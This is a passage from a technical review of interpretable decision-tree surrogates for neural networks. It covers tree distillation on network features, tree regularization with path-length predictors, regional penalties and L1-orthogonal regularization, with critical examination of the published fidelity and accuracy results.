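| CART tree | 21.2% | 1,381 | 619 |

The 31-node tree has one leaf per class, so any smaller tree would leave out a class. The CART result shows that good features are not enough if each test can use only one of them.

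On MNIST, the gain from using features is easier to isolate because the same algorithm has also produced trees on raw pixels. The best pixel tree had 75 nodes and an error of 5.69%. A 27-node tree on the features of LeNet5, a small convolutional network, had an error of 1.67%, compared with 0.61% for the network. These error rates put the feature tree's fidelity to LeNet5 between 97.7% and 98.9%. Frosst and Hinton's distilled soft tree, which worked on pixels, had a fidelity of at most 97.6% to its own teacher.

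For VGG16, the same calculation gives a much wider range, from 85.3% to 98.9% for the 39-node tree. Hada and colleagues trained their trees on the true labels, arguing that this is equivalent to using the network's predictions because the network made almost no errors on the training images. It did make errors on the test images, and nothing in this training specifically pushed the tree to reproduce them. Hada and colleagues compare the two models' test predictions class by class, and the agreement looks nearly perfect, but they give no overall figure.

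Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, train the tree on the network's answers instead. They also multiply the penalty at each node by a power of the number of training examples the node handles. In ordinary TAO, the same penalty has less effect at the root, which handles every example, than at a deep node, which handles few, so the root keeps many more weights. The scaling lets the user even this out.

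Their network was a LeNet-5 for Fashion MNIST, small images of clothing in ten classes. In the extended version of the paper, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán report a tree with 12 leaves, 1,298 nonzero parameters and a test error of 11.7%. The layers it replaced had 59,134 parameters and an error about one percentage point lower. The best CART tree on the same features had 5,567 nodes and an error of 23.4%. An axis-aligned tree fitted with TAO was only slightly better, with 4,400 nodes and an error of 21.8%, so the single-feature tests hurt more than CART's greedy search did.

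A tree with 12 leaves is small by most standards, but its tests use many features. The root uses 122 of the 400 features, the test separating sneakers from bags uses 32, and the test separating coats from shirts uses 193. Classifying one image involves between 314 and 604 nonzero weights, depending on its path through the tree. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán call a tree "approximately functionally equivalent" to the layers it replaces if their predictions are nearly identical on the training and test data. However, they report error rates, which don't measure how often the predictions match. Two models with errors near 11% and 12% could disagree on as many as 22% of images.

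In *Knowledge Distillation of Convolutional Neural Networks through Feature Map Transformation*, Srinivas and Sheet (2024) used five-leaf trees with only axis-aligned tests. On three sets of medical images, the trees were 68.1%, 82.4% and 89.8% accurate, compared with 78.5%, 91.5% and 96.5% for the networks. The abstract describes the trees as being as good as the network, but they were about 7 to 10 points less accurate.

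The choice of features makes these losses look worse. The trees received four numbers per image, the outputs from which the network calculates its class probabilities. For the retinal scans, which have four classes, these are the class scores, so picking the highest would have reproduced the network's answer every time. A test that compares one score with a fixed threshold can't check which of two scores is higher, so the tree lost nine points on a step that the network performs with a simple comparison.

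### Checking the tree's findings in the network

Someone who studies a surrogate may learn only about the surrogate. For example, the tree might rely on feature 57 to recognize huskies while the network uses other features. Hada and colleagues raise this problem and test for it by changing the features inside the network.

Their method depends on the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative. Suppose a node has the weights (2, −1, 0) and sends an input right if the weighted sum is positive. The features (0.5, 0.8, 0.3) give 0.2, so the input goes right. Setting the first feature to zero changes the sum to −0.8, and the input goes left. No input could then go right, because the only positive weight multiplies a zero. This requires the node's constant to be close to zero, as it was in their trees. Doing the same at every node on a path forces all inputs to one leaf.

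Altering these features changes the tree's predictions as intended, by construction. Hada and colleagues then passed the altered features to the network's unchanged layers, and in most cases the network's predictions changed in the same way. They could make the network assign almost every image to a class of their choice, or hardly ever predict a given class. This required changing around 200 of the 8,192 features in VGG16 and 40 of the 800 in LeNet5. When they instead switched off every feature that the 39-node tree doesn't use, 83% of the total, the network classified about as well as before.

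Hada and colleagues also tested the features themselves by mixing them with a rotation, which loses no information, and fitting new trees. Without a penalty on the weights, the error was the same as before. When they forced the tree to use few features, the error rose to 11.3%. Small groups of individual units therefore carry information about particular classes, and a sparse tree can find these groups.

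These interventions are better evidence about the network than high fidelity alone, because they test what the network does when the features change. They show which units matter for a class, but not what in the image makes those units respond. Hada and colleagues say that researchers have no systematic way to find this out.

A convolutional unit receives input from only a limited area of the image, so Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán can map the areas that supply the units with nonzero weights at a node. The node that separates sneakers from bags draws mostly on the upper left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has a gap. One oddly shaped bag lacked the corner, and both the tree and the network classified it as a shoe. After Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán drew the corner in, both classified it correctly.

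## How can a network be trained so that a small tree fits it?

The trees described so far had to imitate boundaries that networks had learned without regard for trees. Neural-backed decision trees were a partial exception, because their extra loss changed the network to suit the tree, but they tested learned features instead of the raw inputs. Tree regularization makes a small axis-aligned tree on the raw inputs part of the training goal. Wu and colleagues observe that a large network can usually reach about the same accuracy with many different class boundaries. Some of these should be easier for a tree to follow, so training can favour them. *TreePIN²* (2026) instead uses a fitted tree to initialize a network, then trains the network further.

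### A penalty on path length

For a given set of network weights W, Wu and colleagues compute the penalty in four steps:

1. Run the network on the training inputs and turn each predicted probability into a yes or a no.
2. Fit an ordinary tree to the inputs, with the network's answers as labels.
3. Prune the tree from the leaves upwards, removing a node whenever this lowers the error on held-out examples.
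4. Send a reference set of inputs down the tree and average the number of tests they meet.

The result is the average path length, Ω(W). Training then minimizes

Σ_n loss(y_n, ŷ(x_n, W)) + λ Ω(W)

where y_n is the true label of input x_n, ŷ is the network's predicted probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose inputs are uniform over the unit square and the diagonal x1 + x2 = 1 separates the true classes. For simplicity, suppose also that the loss is the error rate and that the tree for the diagonal needs six tests on average. The table compares four boundaries that a flexible network could learn.

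| Positive class according to the network | Error | Average path length | Gives the lowest total if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 > 1 | 0% | 6 | Below 0.038 |
| x1 > 2/3 or x2 > 2/3 | 16.7% | 1.67 | 0.038 to 0.125 |
| x1 > 0.5 | 25% | 1 | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| Nowhere | 50% | 0 | Above 0.25 |

As λ grows, the best network becomes easier to approximate with a small tree but less accurate. The loss of accuracy is severe here because the labels follow a slanted line. With noisy labels, a mild penalty can improve accuracy because some of the detail it removes is noise.

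The penalty Ω measures how long the fitted tree is, but not how well it matches the network. A tree that could keep splitting would closely match the network's predictions on the training data, but Wu and colleagues required at least 1,000 examples in each leaf for their medical data and 5,000 for speech. If the network's predictions vary within a group too small to split, the tree gets some of them wrong without increasing the penalty.

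### Learning to predict the penalty

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would change the loss. A tiny change usually leaves every yes-or-no answer on the training data the same, so the tree and its path length don't change either. When an answer does flip, the tree can change abruptly. The path length is therefore a step function of the weights, with a slope of zero on each step and no slope at the jumps.

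Wu and colleagues replace Ω with an estimate, Ω̂, from a second network. This path-length predictor takes the complete list of the main network's weights as its input and has one hidden layer of 25 units. They train it to minimize

Σ_j (Ω(W_j) − Ω̂(W_j; ξ))² + ε‖ξ‖²

where ξ stands for the predictor's own weights, and W_1 to W_J are versions of the main network whose true path lengths they have computed by fitting trees. The last term, with a small constant ε, discourages large weights in the predictor. The main network then minimizes the same total as before, with Ω̂ in place of Ω. Because Ω̂ changes gradually with W, gradient descent can work out how each weight affects it.

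Examples for the predictor are scarce because each training step of the main network yields one new weight vector. Wu and colleagues typically used 50 pairs of weights and path lengths for artificial data and 100 for real data. To get more examples early on, they drew weight vectors at random and fitted trees to the resulting networks. They also used the weights of unpenalized networks trained from several random starting points. Later in training, the early examples no longer resemble the current network, so they trained the predictor only on examples from a moving window of recent epochs (passes through the training data). On real data, they retrained it every 25 epochs.

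A predictor with 100 hidden units did worse than one with 25. It estimated path lengths extremely well for a few iterations and then deteriorated quickly. In the 2019 preprint of *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues report that they also tried to do without a predictor, by estimating slopes from small perturbations and by using search algorithms that need no slopes. These methods were either far too slow or got stuck in poor solutions.

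### The noisy parabola

The first experiment used 500 random points in the unit square, labelled positive if they lay above the curve x2 = 5(x1 − 0.5)² + 0.4. Wu and colleagues then flipped the labels of 10% of the points near the curve and held out 30% of all points for testing. They gave their network hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units, far more than the task requires, so that it would overfit without a penalty.

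A short tree can do well on this task because the positive region is cup-shaped, and a box roughly fills it. The box with x1 between 0.24 and 0.76 and x2 above 0.49 agrees with the noiseless curve on about 93% of the square. A tree needs only three tests to describe this box, and if it tests x2 first, inputs go through 1.9 tests on average.

Wu and colleagues compared tree regularization with two standard penalties, L1, the sum of the absolute weights, and L2, which is based on their squares. They measured prediction quality by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. For average path lengths below 5, tree regularization produced networks with higher AUCs than L1 or L2 did at any strength.

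The class boundaries show why. Strong L1 or L2 penalties made them nearly straight, so they fitted the data badly. The tree penalty turned them into horizontal and vertical segments. A slanted line needs only small weights, so L1 and L2 do not discourage it, but the tree penalty penalizes it heavily.

In *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) repeated the experiment with ReLU hidden units. They too found that only tree regularization combined high accuracy with short trees on this task.

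### Sequences, patients and speech

Most of the other experiments used gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks. A GRU network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Its units use smooth functions instead of max(0, z), so it is not a ReLU network.

The artificial task had 100 sequences of 50 steps, with 14 on/off features at each step. A random process with five hidden states generated the first seven features, and an unrelated process generated the other seven as noise. A step was positive only if the first process was in its first state and feature 1 was on. With a strong penalty, the tree fitted to the network predicted the positive class when features 1 and 4 were on and feature 5 was off.

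Wu and colleagues regard this tree as consistent with the true rule, and it is a reasonable approximation. But under the probabilities in the journal version, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, feature 4 is on only half the time in the first state, so the tree misses half of the positive steps. The second state can also produce the pattern the tree tests for. Over a long sequence, the tree would be wrong on about 9.6% of steps, compared with 14.7% for a rule that always answers "no".

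On this task, the penalized networks reached an AUC of about 0.9 with a path length of 10, while networks with L1 or L2 penalties needed more than 25. These lengths are hard to reconcile with their definition, because no path can usefully test more than 14 on/off features, yet the appendix to the original paper lists averages of up to 37.1 for GRU networks. The same appendix calls the quantity "node count", so the numbers may refer to all the nodes in a tree. We can still use them to rank the methods if Wu and colleagues counted the same way for each, but they may not show how many tests a person would have to make.

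The three real datasets were much larger. The first covered 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and gave 35 vital signs and laboratory results for each hour. The network predicted five outcomes, including death and the need for mechanical ventilation. The second covered 53,236 patients with HIV and gave 40 features for each period of four to six months, and the network predicted 15 outcomes. The third contained recordings of 630 English speakers, and the task was to detect consonants that stop the flow of air, such as "b" and "g".

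At matched path lengths, the tree penalty gave higher AUCs than L1 or L2 on all three:

| Task | Path lengths compared | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis outcomes | 2 to 10 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| HIV, low count of CD4 immune cells | 10 to 15 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| HIV, failure to take drugs as prescribed | 19 to 25 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Speech | 20 to 30 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

Every method did poorly on the HIV drug outcome at shorter path lengths. The sepsis results come from a test set of only 294 patients.

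Readers can use the appendix to compare the networks with simpler models. Each entry below gives the AUC, then the path length in brackets. For sepsis and HIV, the path length is a sum over several outcomes, each with its own tree.

| Model | Speech | Sepsis, ventilation | HIV, death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, no tree penalty | 0.962 (69) | 0.878 (94) | 0.822 (67) |
| GRU, moderate penalty | 0.900 (28) | 0.834 (48) | 0.817 (50) |
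| GRU, strong penalty | 0.708 (17) | 0.675 (26) | 0.758 (24) |
| Plain tree trained on the true labels | 0.867 (59) | 0.851 (76) | 0.760 (62) |
| Logistic regression | 0.775 (23) | 0.824 (32) | 0.703 (39) |

The moderate penalty worked best on speech, where the network had a higher AUC than the plain tree and less than half the path length. It also worked well for HIV deaths, where the AUC barely fell. The results for ventilation were less favourable. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.824 with a path length of 32, whereas the network's AUC had dropped to 0.675 by the time its path length reached 26. A much milder penalty than those in the table did help, raising the AUC slightly to 0.881 and shortening the path length from 94 to 61.

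Wu and colleagues also combined the GRU network with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that assigns each step to one of a fixed number of states. The GRU network only had to correct the simpler model's errors, and the tree only had to imitate those corrections. On speech, this hybrid had an AUC of 0.929 with a path length of 10. But the AUC was still 0.913 with a path length of zero, when the hidden Markov model made every prediction alone. The short tree therefore explains a small part of the hybrid's predictions, and a person would also have to work through the hidden Markov model.

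### The AUC belongs to the network

In these comparisons, the AUC of a penalized network is measured on the network, but the path length is measured on the tree that imitates it. For a plain tree, both are measured on the same model. An AUC of 0.900 and a path length of 28 for a penalized network therefore do not mean that the imitating tree has an AUC of 0.900.

Wu and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the imitating trees, and fidelity only loosely bounds it. The comparison with L1 and L2 is fair because the AUC always comes from a network. The comparison with plain trees favours the penalized networks because it compares the AUC of a tree that a person can follow with that of a network, which is not readable in the same way.

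### Fidelity and the commoner class

On test data, the trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of examples. Agreement was lowest for predicting in-hospital deaths among sepsis patients and highest for predicting deaths and the onset of AIDS among HIV patients. It was 85% on the speech task.

As in the credit card example, a tree with no tests could reach the same fidelity if the network gave one answer often enough. This depends on how often the network itself gives that answer, which can differ from the rate in the data. Wu and colleagues do not report the network's rates for the medical or speech tasks, so their fidelities could be due to close imitation or just to a rare class.

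For the artificial sequences, the journal version shows two trees with the number of examples at each node. The network trained with a weak penalty output "no" on 3,897 of 5,000 steps (78%), and the one trained with a strong penalty did so on 4,413 (88%). A tree that always output "no" would therefore have a fidelity of 78% to the first network and 88% to the second. The published fidelity for this task is 88%, ten points above the first baseline but no better than the second. However, both printed trees match their networks on all 5,000 steps, so the published figure evidently comes from another network, whose rate of "no" outputs is unknown.

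The parabola gives a clearer result. The positive region covers about 28% of the square, so always answering "no" would agree with an accurate network on about 72% of inputs. Schaaf and colleagues measured a fidelity of 96%, but they measured the same for trees fitted to networks trained without any penalty. Tree regularization raised fidelity from 96% to 97% on a small dataset of iris flowers and from 93% to 95% on breast cancer data, differences about as large as the variation between runs. Schaaf and colleagues had chosen the shortest trees whose networks still predicted as well as unpenalized ones. In these tests, the penalty therefore mainly shortened the trees and had little effect on how closely they matched the networks.

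### Can a predictor read every weight?

The predictor's input grows with the main network. The largest sepsis network had 41,400 weights, so the first layer of its predictor, with 25 hidden units, needed more than a million weights. Wu and colleagues trained this predictor on about 100 labelled pairs. For a network with 10 million weights, the first layer would need 250 million.

They show that the predicted path length stays close to the true one during training. This is encouraging, but gradient descent uses the predictor's slopes, and accurate values do not guarantee accurate slopes. For example, if the main network's weights drifted steadily in one direction while the path length fell, a predictor could fit all the recent values by measuring how far the weights had drifted. It would then give almost no reliable information about how changing a weight that had hardly moved would affect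 the path length.

Many different weight vectors can also describe the same network. Renumbering the units in a hidden layer rearranges the weights but leaves every output the same, so a layer of 100 units has 100! equivalent arrangements. The predictor has no built-in way to treat them as equivalent. This may explain why examples from restarted networks were less useful than Wu and colleagues first thought. By the 2019 preprint, they had concluded that random weights and restarts "introduced more noise than signal".

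*Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) instead creates each new example by taking a weighted average of weight vectors from the last stretch of training and fitting a tree to compute its true path length. This reduced the predictor's mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. In a separate comparison, fixing the random choices that the tree-fitting program makes reduced the error from 0.116 to 0.024, because the same network then always produced the same tree. Averages of recent vectors resemble the current network far more than random weights do, but they contain no information about directions in which training has not yet moved, so the problem with slopes remains.

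The same paper revises an earlier claim about stability. In the original experiments on the artificial sequences, seven of ten strongly penalized networks with different random starting weights produced the same tree structure, and the other three trees shared many of its tests. The sepsis trees were also nearly identical across runs. With a very weak penalty, the trees varied widely. The later paper reports that the predictor's accuracy depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often ended in different solutions, "making tree regularization unreliable". The earlier evidence of stability came mostly from an easy task with a simple underlying rule. A strong penalty also creates some stability automatically, since in the extreme case every run ends with a tree that has no tests.

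Training time varies just as much. For a GRU network with ten state units on the speech data, an epoch took 3,977 seconds with predictor training, compared with 2,116 seconds under an L2 penalty. Since the predictor needs retraining only once every 25 epochs, the average is 2,191 seconds. Wu and colleagues say that training takes less than twice as long, but on the sepsis data an epoch with predictor training took 2,015 seconds, compared with 822 for an ordinary GRU network. With the same schedule, the sepsis average would be about 870 seconds.

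For small networks, the predictor can take up most of the training time. Schaaf and colleagues took 2,842 seconds to train a network on the parabola with tree regularization and 43 seconds with a simpler penalty computed directly from the weights. Tree regularization took about 30 times as long as the simpler penalty on the iris data and about 73 times as long on the breast cancer data.

### What carries over to ReLU classifiers

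The method applies to a ReLU classifier without change. Steps 1 to 4 use only the network's inputs and outputs, and the predictor can take any list of weights as input. The penalty also suits ReLU networks in one respect, because it can favor a class boundary made of horizontal and vertical pieces no matter how many activation regions the network has.

The numbers from the GRU experiments do not carry over as easily to a classifier that receives all its inputs at once. On the artificial sequences, the tree tested only the 14 features of a single step, while the network could also use information from earlier steps. Some of the disagreement between them may come from this difference. Fidelity might be higher for a classifier that receives all its inputs at once, as it was in the tests by Schaaf and colleagues, but those used different and mostly easier data.

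Direct evidence on ReLU networks is mixed. Schaaf and colleagues tried tree regularization on eight datasets and got usable results on only three: the parabola, the iris flowers and the breast cancer data. On the others, they struggled to reduce the path length by increasing the penalty. These failures included modest problems, such as predicting who survived the Titanic using hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units. They suspect the cause is the large number of adjustable parameters in the two networks.

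The inventors of the method had similar difficulties. In the 2019 preprint, they trained networks with five hidden layers of 64 or 128 leaky ReLU units, which output a small fraction of a negative sum instead of zero. The tasks were to predict customers' responses to a bank's marketing, classify telescope signals, predict incomes and rate wines. As they strengthened the tree penalty, the networks' performance fell quickly, and they found few networks that combined short trees with good predictions. They had a reason to stress these failures, because they were arguing for a newer penalty that allows a separate tree in each part of the input space, but the independent results are similar.

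### What the network adds if people follow the tree

A hospital could discard the network after training and use the tree to make its predictions, as Frosst and Hinton do with their soft trees. The network's AUC would then no longer matter. The right comparison would be whether the tree from the penalized network is more accurate than a tree of the same length trained on the true labels. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Schaaf and colleagues report this comparison for tree regularization.

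The hospital could instead use the network for its predictions and show the tree as an explanation, which is the use Wu and colleagues have in mind. They consider perfect fidelity undesirable because they want the network to do better than the tree on difficult examples. But for yes-or-no decisions, the network can improve on the tree's accuracy only where the two disagree, and in those cases the tree misrepresents the network's answer. The network can still give finer probabilities than the tree, which help when doctors need to rank patients by risk.

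When the network and the tree disagree on a two-class problem, exactly one of them is right. Suppose they disagree on 10% of patients and the network is right for 70% of them. The network then corrects the tree's errors on 7% of all patients and introduces new errors on 3%, so using it instead of the tree raises accuracy by four percentage points. If the network is right in only half of the disagreements, the two models are equally accurate. A program could run both and flag the disagreements for a doctor, but the published results do not include how often the network is right in those cases.

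The trees may be more useful for finding faults than for making decisions. An intensive-care specialist examined two of the sepsis trees. The tree for ventilation relied on measures of breathing, which the specialist considered sensible. The tree for in-hospital deaths predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some young patients with it. This odd pattern led to hypotheses about important variables missing from the data. Wu and colleagues did not show the specialist a plain tree trained on the same records, which might have revealed the same problem without a network.

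## What if one tree for the whole input space is too crude?

A short tree has few tests, so it fits poorly when different groups of inputs need different rules. Doctors in intensive care, for example, don't judge a patient recovering from heart surgery the same way as one with pneumonia. Under a strong global tree penalty, a network may lose much of its accuracy before its tree is short enough to follow. Wu and colleagues proposed regional tree regularization to address this. Experts divide the inputs into regions they already use, such as hospital units, and the training penalty depends on a separate tree for each region. All regions still share the weights of a single network.

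### Combining the regional penalties

For each region r, the method fits a tree to the network's predictions on that region's training inputs and computes the tree's average path length, Ω_r. It must then combine these lengths into one penalty.

The simplest choice is the sum, Ω_1 + … + Ω_R. Removing one test then lowers the penalty equally in every region, so training removes tests where accuracy falls least. Suppose a small region holds 5% of all inputs, half of them positive, and a single test separates its classes. Dropping that test misclassifies 2.5% of all inputs. If the tree for the other region has a path length of 8, and shortening it by one test lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points, a stronger penalty first removes the small region's test. The model then predicts one class for every input in that region, while the complex region stays complex. In an experiment with two regions,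 Wu and colleagues saw one region collapse to a single prediction in this way.

Penalizing only the largest Ω_r avoids this, because a region with a short tree adds nothing to the penalty. But training then simplifies only one region at a time. While it shortens the longest tree, another region can become more complex if that improves accuracy, until its tree is the longest. The penalty then applies to that region, and the first can become complex again. Networks trained this way needed about 900 epochs, nine times as many as with other penalties.

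Wu and colleagues therefore used sparsemax, a function that gives region r the weight

p_r = max(Ω_r − τ, 0)

where τ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. For path lengths of 5.0, 4.6 and 2.0, τ is 4.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The two longest trees share the penalty, and the simple region escapes it. The more common softmax function would give 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03. Its weights never reach zero, and in experiments it oversimplified easy regions just as the sum did. (The published algorithm sorts the path lengths from shortest to longest, which gives weights that don't add up to 1. The order should be the reverse.)

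Since no weight can exceed 1, sparsemax gives weights above zero only to trees within one test of the longest. When one tree is clearly the longest, sparsemax therefore gives the same result as the maximum. The two differ when a different region's tree is about to become the longest, which is where the maximum causes trouble.

Each region also needs its own path-length predictor, which makes training more delicate. In a test with 25 regions, Wu and colleagues found that the penalty had almost no effect unless the predictors also learned from averages of recent weight vectors. A high learning rate produced a network with a trivial boundary.

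### Five rectangles

The clearest numbers come from an artificial task with two features. The correct classification consists of five rectangles side by side, each 1 wide and 0.5 high. The first three are at the same height and the last two are slightly higher. The networks learned from 250 points, 5% of which had flipped labels. Each region covered one rectangle's stretch of the horizontal axis.

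| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length per region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 on the weights | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| Global tree | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Regional trees, sum | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Regional trees, maximum | 92.9% | 8.1 |
| Regional trees, sparsemax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

Sparsemax matched the maximum and beat the sum on both measures. The global penalty gave the shortest trees, but its network was almost nine points less accurate.

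However, one tree can handle this task with at most three tests per input. It could first test whether the input lies in the first three rectangles or the last two, then compare its height with the top and bottom of the rectangle. The global penalty failed because training did not find this solution, though Wu and colleagues concede that very careful tuning might have found it. The regional networks did not find the simplest boundaries either, since their trees averaged about eight tests and two are enough inside each region.

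### Customers, wines and patients

Wu and colleagues then tested the regional penalty on the bank, telescope, income and wine data, where the global penalty had done badly. They used k-means, an algorithm that groups similar records, to form five regions in each dataset. The regional penalty gave the best predictions among networks with short trees, for instance at path lengths of 3 to 6 for the bank data and 5 to 8 for the income data. Giving the globally penalized network the region number as an extra input did not help, so the advantage came from the penalty and not just from knowing the regions.

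But these regions break the method's own rule. Wu and colleagues say people must understand the regions, because otherwise they won't know which tree applies. To place a customer in a k-means region, a person would have to compare the customer's distances to five cluster centres.

Doctors supplied the regions for the medical tasks. In the intensive-care task, a network predicted whether patients were receiving treatments such as ventilation or sedation. One division had three regions based on the SOFA score, which measures organ failure, and another had five regions, one for each type of care unit. For HIV, the regions were four ranges of immune-cell counts at the start of treatment.

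On both medical datasets, the regional networks had the highest AUCs at short path lengths. The global penalty sometimes barely changed the network, and sometimes produced both long trees and poor predictions. These comparisons used only L2 to penalize the weights, so they provide no evidence about L1. Plain trees trained separately for each region had lower AUCs at the same path length, but this again compares a tree's own AUC with a network's.

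Fidelity was between 87.6% and 91.0% on the six real datasets. Wu and colleagues do not report fidelity for globally penalized networks on the same tasks, or how often the regional networks gave their most common answer. The regional penalty clearly improved the trade-off between the network's accuracy and the length of its trees, but without those figures we can't tell whether it also made the trees more faithful.

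The doctors' reactions are more specific than those in the earlier sepsis study. An intensive-care specialist said that the regions matched the categories they already used for patients. An HIV specialist compared two trees for the same high-risk group, one from a regional network and one trained directly on the group's records, and preferred the first because its tests captured more genetic information about the virus. The sepsis study had no such comparison with a plain tree, but this one involved only one doctor and two trees.

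### The price of having regions

Each region needs a separate tree for each outcome, so the HIV network, which predicted 15 outcomes in four regions, needs 60 trees. A doctor asking one question about one patient needs only one of them, but someone auditing the network has to read them all. The path lengths also leave out the work of finding the right region. This is trivial when the region is a hospital unit, but a tree that sorts inputs into five equally common regions needs at least 2.4 tests on average.

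Computing time grows more slowly than the number of regions. On the intensive-care data, preparing examples and retraining the predictor took about 27 seconds per epoch for the global penalty and 46 seconds for five regions. An epoch with an L2 penalty took 2.4 seconds.

The choice of regions is harder to quantify. After seeing the trees, the intensive-care specialist suggested new regions that combined the SOFA score with whether the patient was on a ventilator. Testing these would require retraining the network.

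A program can also learn the regions. *Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear function, called the gate, to send each input to one of a few small trees. Training alternates between fitting the trees and adjusting the gate. If the gate gives three trees probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for an example, and the trees assign probabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 to its true class, the gate's new targets are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.05. The user sets the number of regions or has the program estimate it.

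On the two-unit network, such a gate could split the square along the diagonal, so each tree would need no tests. But the gate would then be an oblique test. To keep the gate readable, Brüggenjürgen and colleagues offer a version that uses only two features and can be plotted. They trained on true labels, but a network's predictions could replace them.

Cheng and colleagues object that a division learned from the inputs may not reflect how the network divides them. They instead derive regions from the trained network's internal structure and fit linear models in them rather than trees.

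### A penalty that needs no tree

Schaaf and colleagues drop both the tree and the predictor from training. Their L1-orthogonal regularization is a formula in the network's weights:

λ₁ Σ_l ‖W_l‖₁ + λ_orth Σ_l ‖W_lᵀW_l − I‖₁

Each column of W_l holds the incoming weights of one unit in layer l, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖₁ is again the sum of absolute values. The first term is the ordinary L1 penalty. The entries of W_lᵀW_l are the inner products of the units' weight vectors, so the second term is zero when every vector has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others.

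A first-layer unit switches along a line at right angles to its weight vector. If only one weight is nonzero, the line is parallel to an axis, like the tests in an axis-aligned tree. Sparse weights alone could leave many units testing the same feature, and the second term discourages this. For two units and two features, the terms compare as follows, before multiplying by λ₁ and λ_orth:

| Weight vectors | First term | Second term |
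|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 2.8 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1), as in the two-unit network | 4 | 6 |

Only the first pair does best on both terms, and it gives one vertical and one horizontal line.

The penalty does not guarantee a boundary that suits a tree, because later layers can combine the units. The network ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1 has the first-layer weights that the penalty favours, yet its class boundary on the unit square is the same diagonal as before. The penalty somewhat discourages such combinations, but it does not measure how large a tree the finished network needs.

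The formula also works poorly with few features. On the noisy parabola, the first layer had 100 units but only two inputs, so at most two nonzero weight vectors could be at right angles to each other. The penalized networks there had short trees but predicted badly. Schaaf and colleagues likewise blame the small number of features, and add that the method needs data whose classes have roughly axis-parallel boundaries.

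On the seven real datasets, L1-orthogonal regularization did as well as or better than the alternatives at combining high AUCs with short trees. Its lead over plain L1 and over ordinary trees was small for the iris and breast cancer data and larger for diabetes diagnosis, the Titanic and mushrooms. For the fidelity comparison, Schaaf and colleagues chose trees by the same rule as for tree regularization:

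| Data | No penalty | L1 | L1-orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| Iris | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Breast cancer | 93% | 93% | 95% |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 86% | 87% | 90% |
| Titanic | 89% | 93% | 94% |
| Mushrooms | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Income | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Hospital readmission | 81% | – | 92% |

The largest gain was on hospital readmissions, where plain L1 has no published result. Elsewhere, the orthogonal term added at most three points over L1 alone. Most machine-learning software already includes L1, so it is a sensible first thing to try.

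Stronger penalties raised fidelity further by making the networks simpler. On the income data, the average path length fell from 39 to 1.7 while fidelity rose from 95% to 100%. But short trees were often less stable. Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights and checked how often all ten trees agreed. On the Titanic data, the trees agreed on every passenger when the path length was 4.7, but on only 70% of passengers when it was 2.4. A very short tree can also leave out too much to be informative. One tree for the mushroom data tested only whether the mushroom had no odour, and its network had an AUC of 0.88.

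### Newer penalties and trainable trees

Halving all of a unit's weights halves its L1 penalty, even though the unit still depends on the same number of features. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (Yang, 2026) avoids this with a penalty that uses only each feature's share of the total absolute weight, ρ_j = |w_j| / Σ_k |w_k|. The effective number of features is 1 / Σ_j ρ_j², so weights of 3 and 1 count as 1.6 features, and so do weights of 6 and 2. The penalty is smaller when a few features hold most of a node's weight.

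Yang applied this to soft trees trained on true labels. On a wine dataset with 13 features, the effective number of features per node fell from 8.9 to 1.5, compared with 5.2 under L1, but accuracy fell from 100% to 93.9%. That is a loss of roughly two wines in a test set of about 36. On small digit images, the effective number fell from 45.3 to 9.1 and accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.6%. The L1 comparison used the same penalty strength for both datasets, and a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap. The formula could also be applied to the hidden units of a ReLU network, but these experiments don't test that.

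Other researchers make the tree itself trainable, often with the straight-through estimator, which uses a hard yes-or-no test to compute the output and the slope of a smooth curve to compute the correction. If a node's weighted sum is 0.3, the hard test returns 1 and has a slope of zero, but training can use the sigmoid's slope of 0.24 instead. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, point out that training then improves a different function from the one it evaluates. They instead write a hard oblique tree exactly as a ReLU network in which only the weights in the tree's tests are trainable. Ordinary gradient descent can then train the tree for classification without approximation, and the resulting trees were the most accurate on every classification dataset they tried. Earlier, Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees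 from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, built networks that are oblique trees by construction, because their output depends only on the activation pattern.

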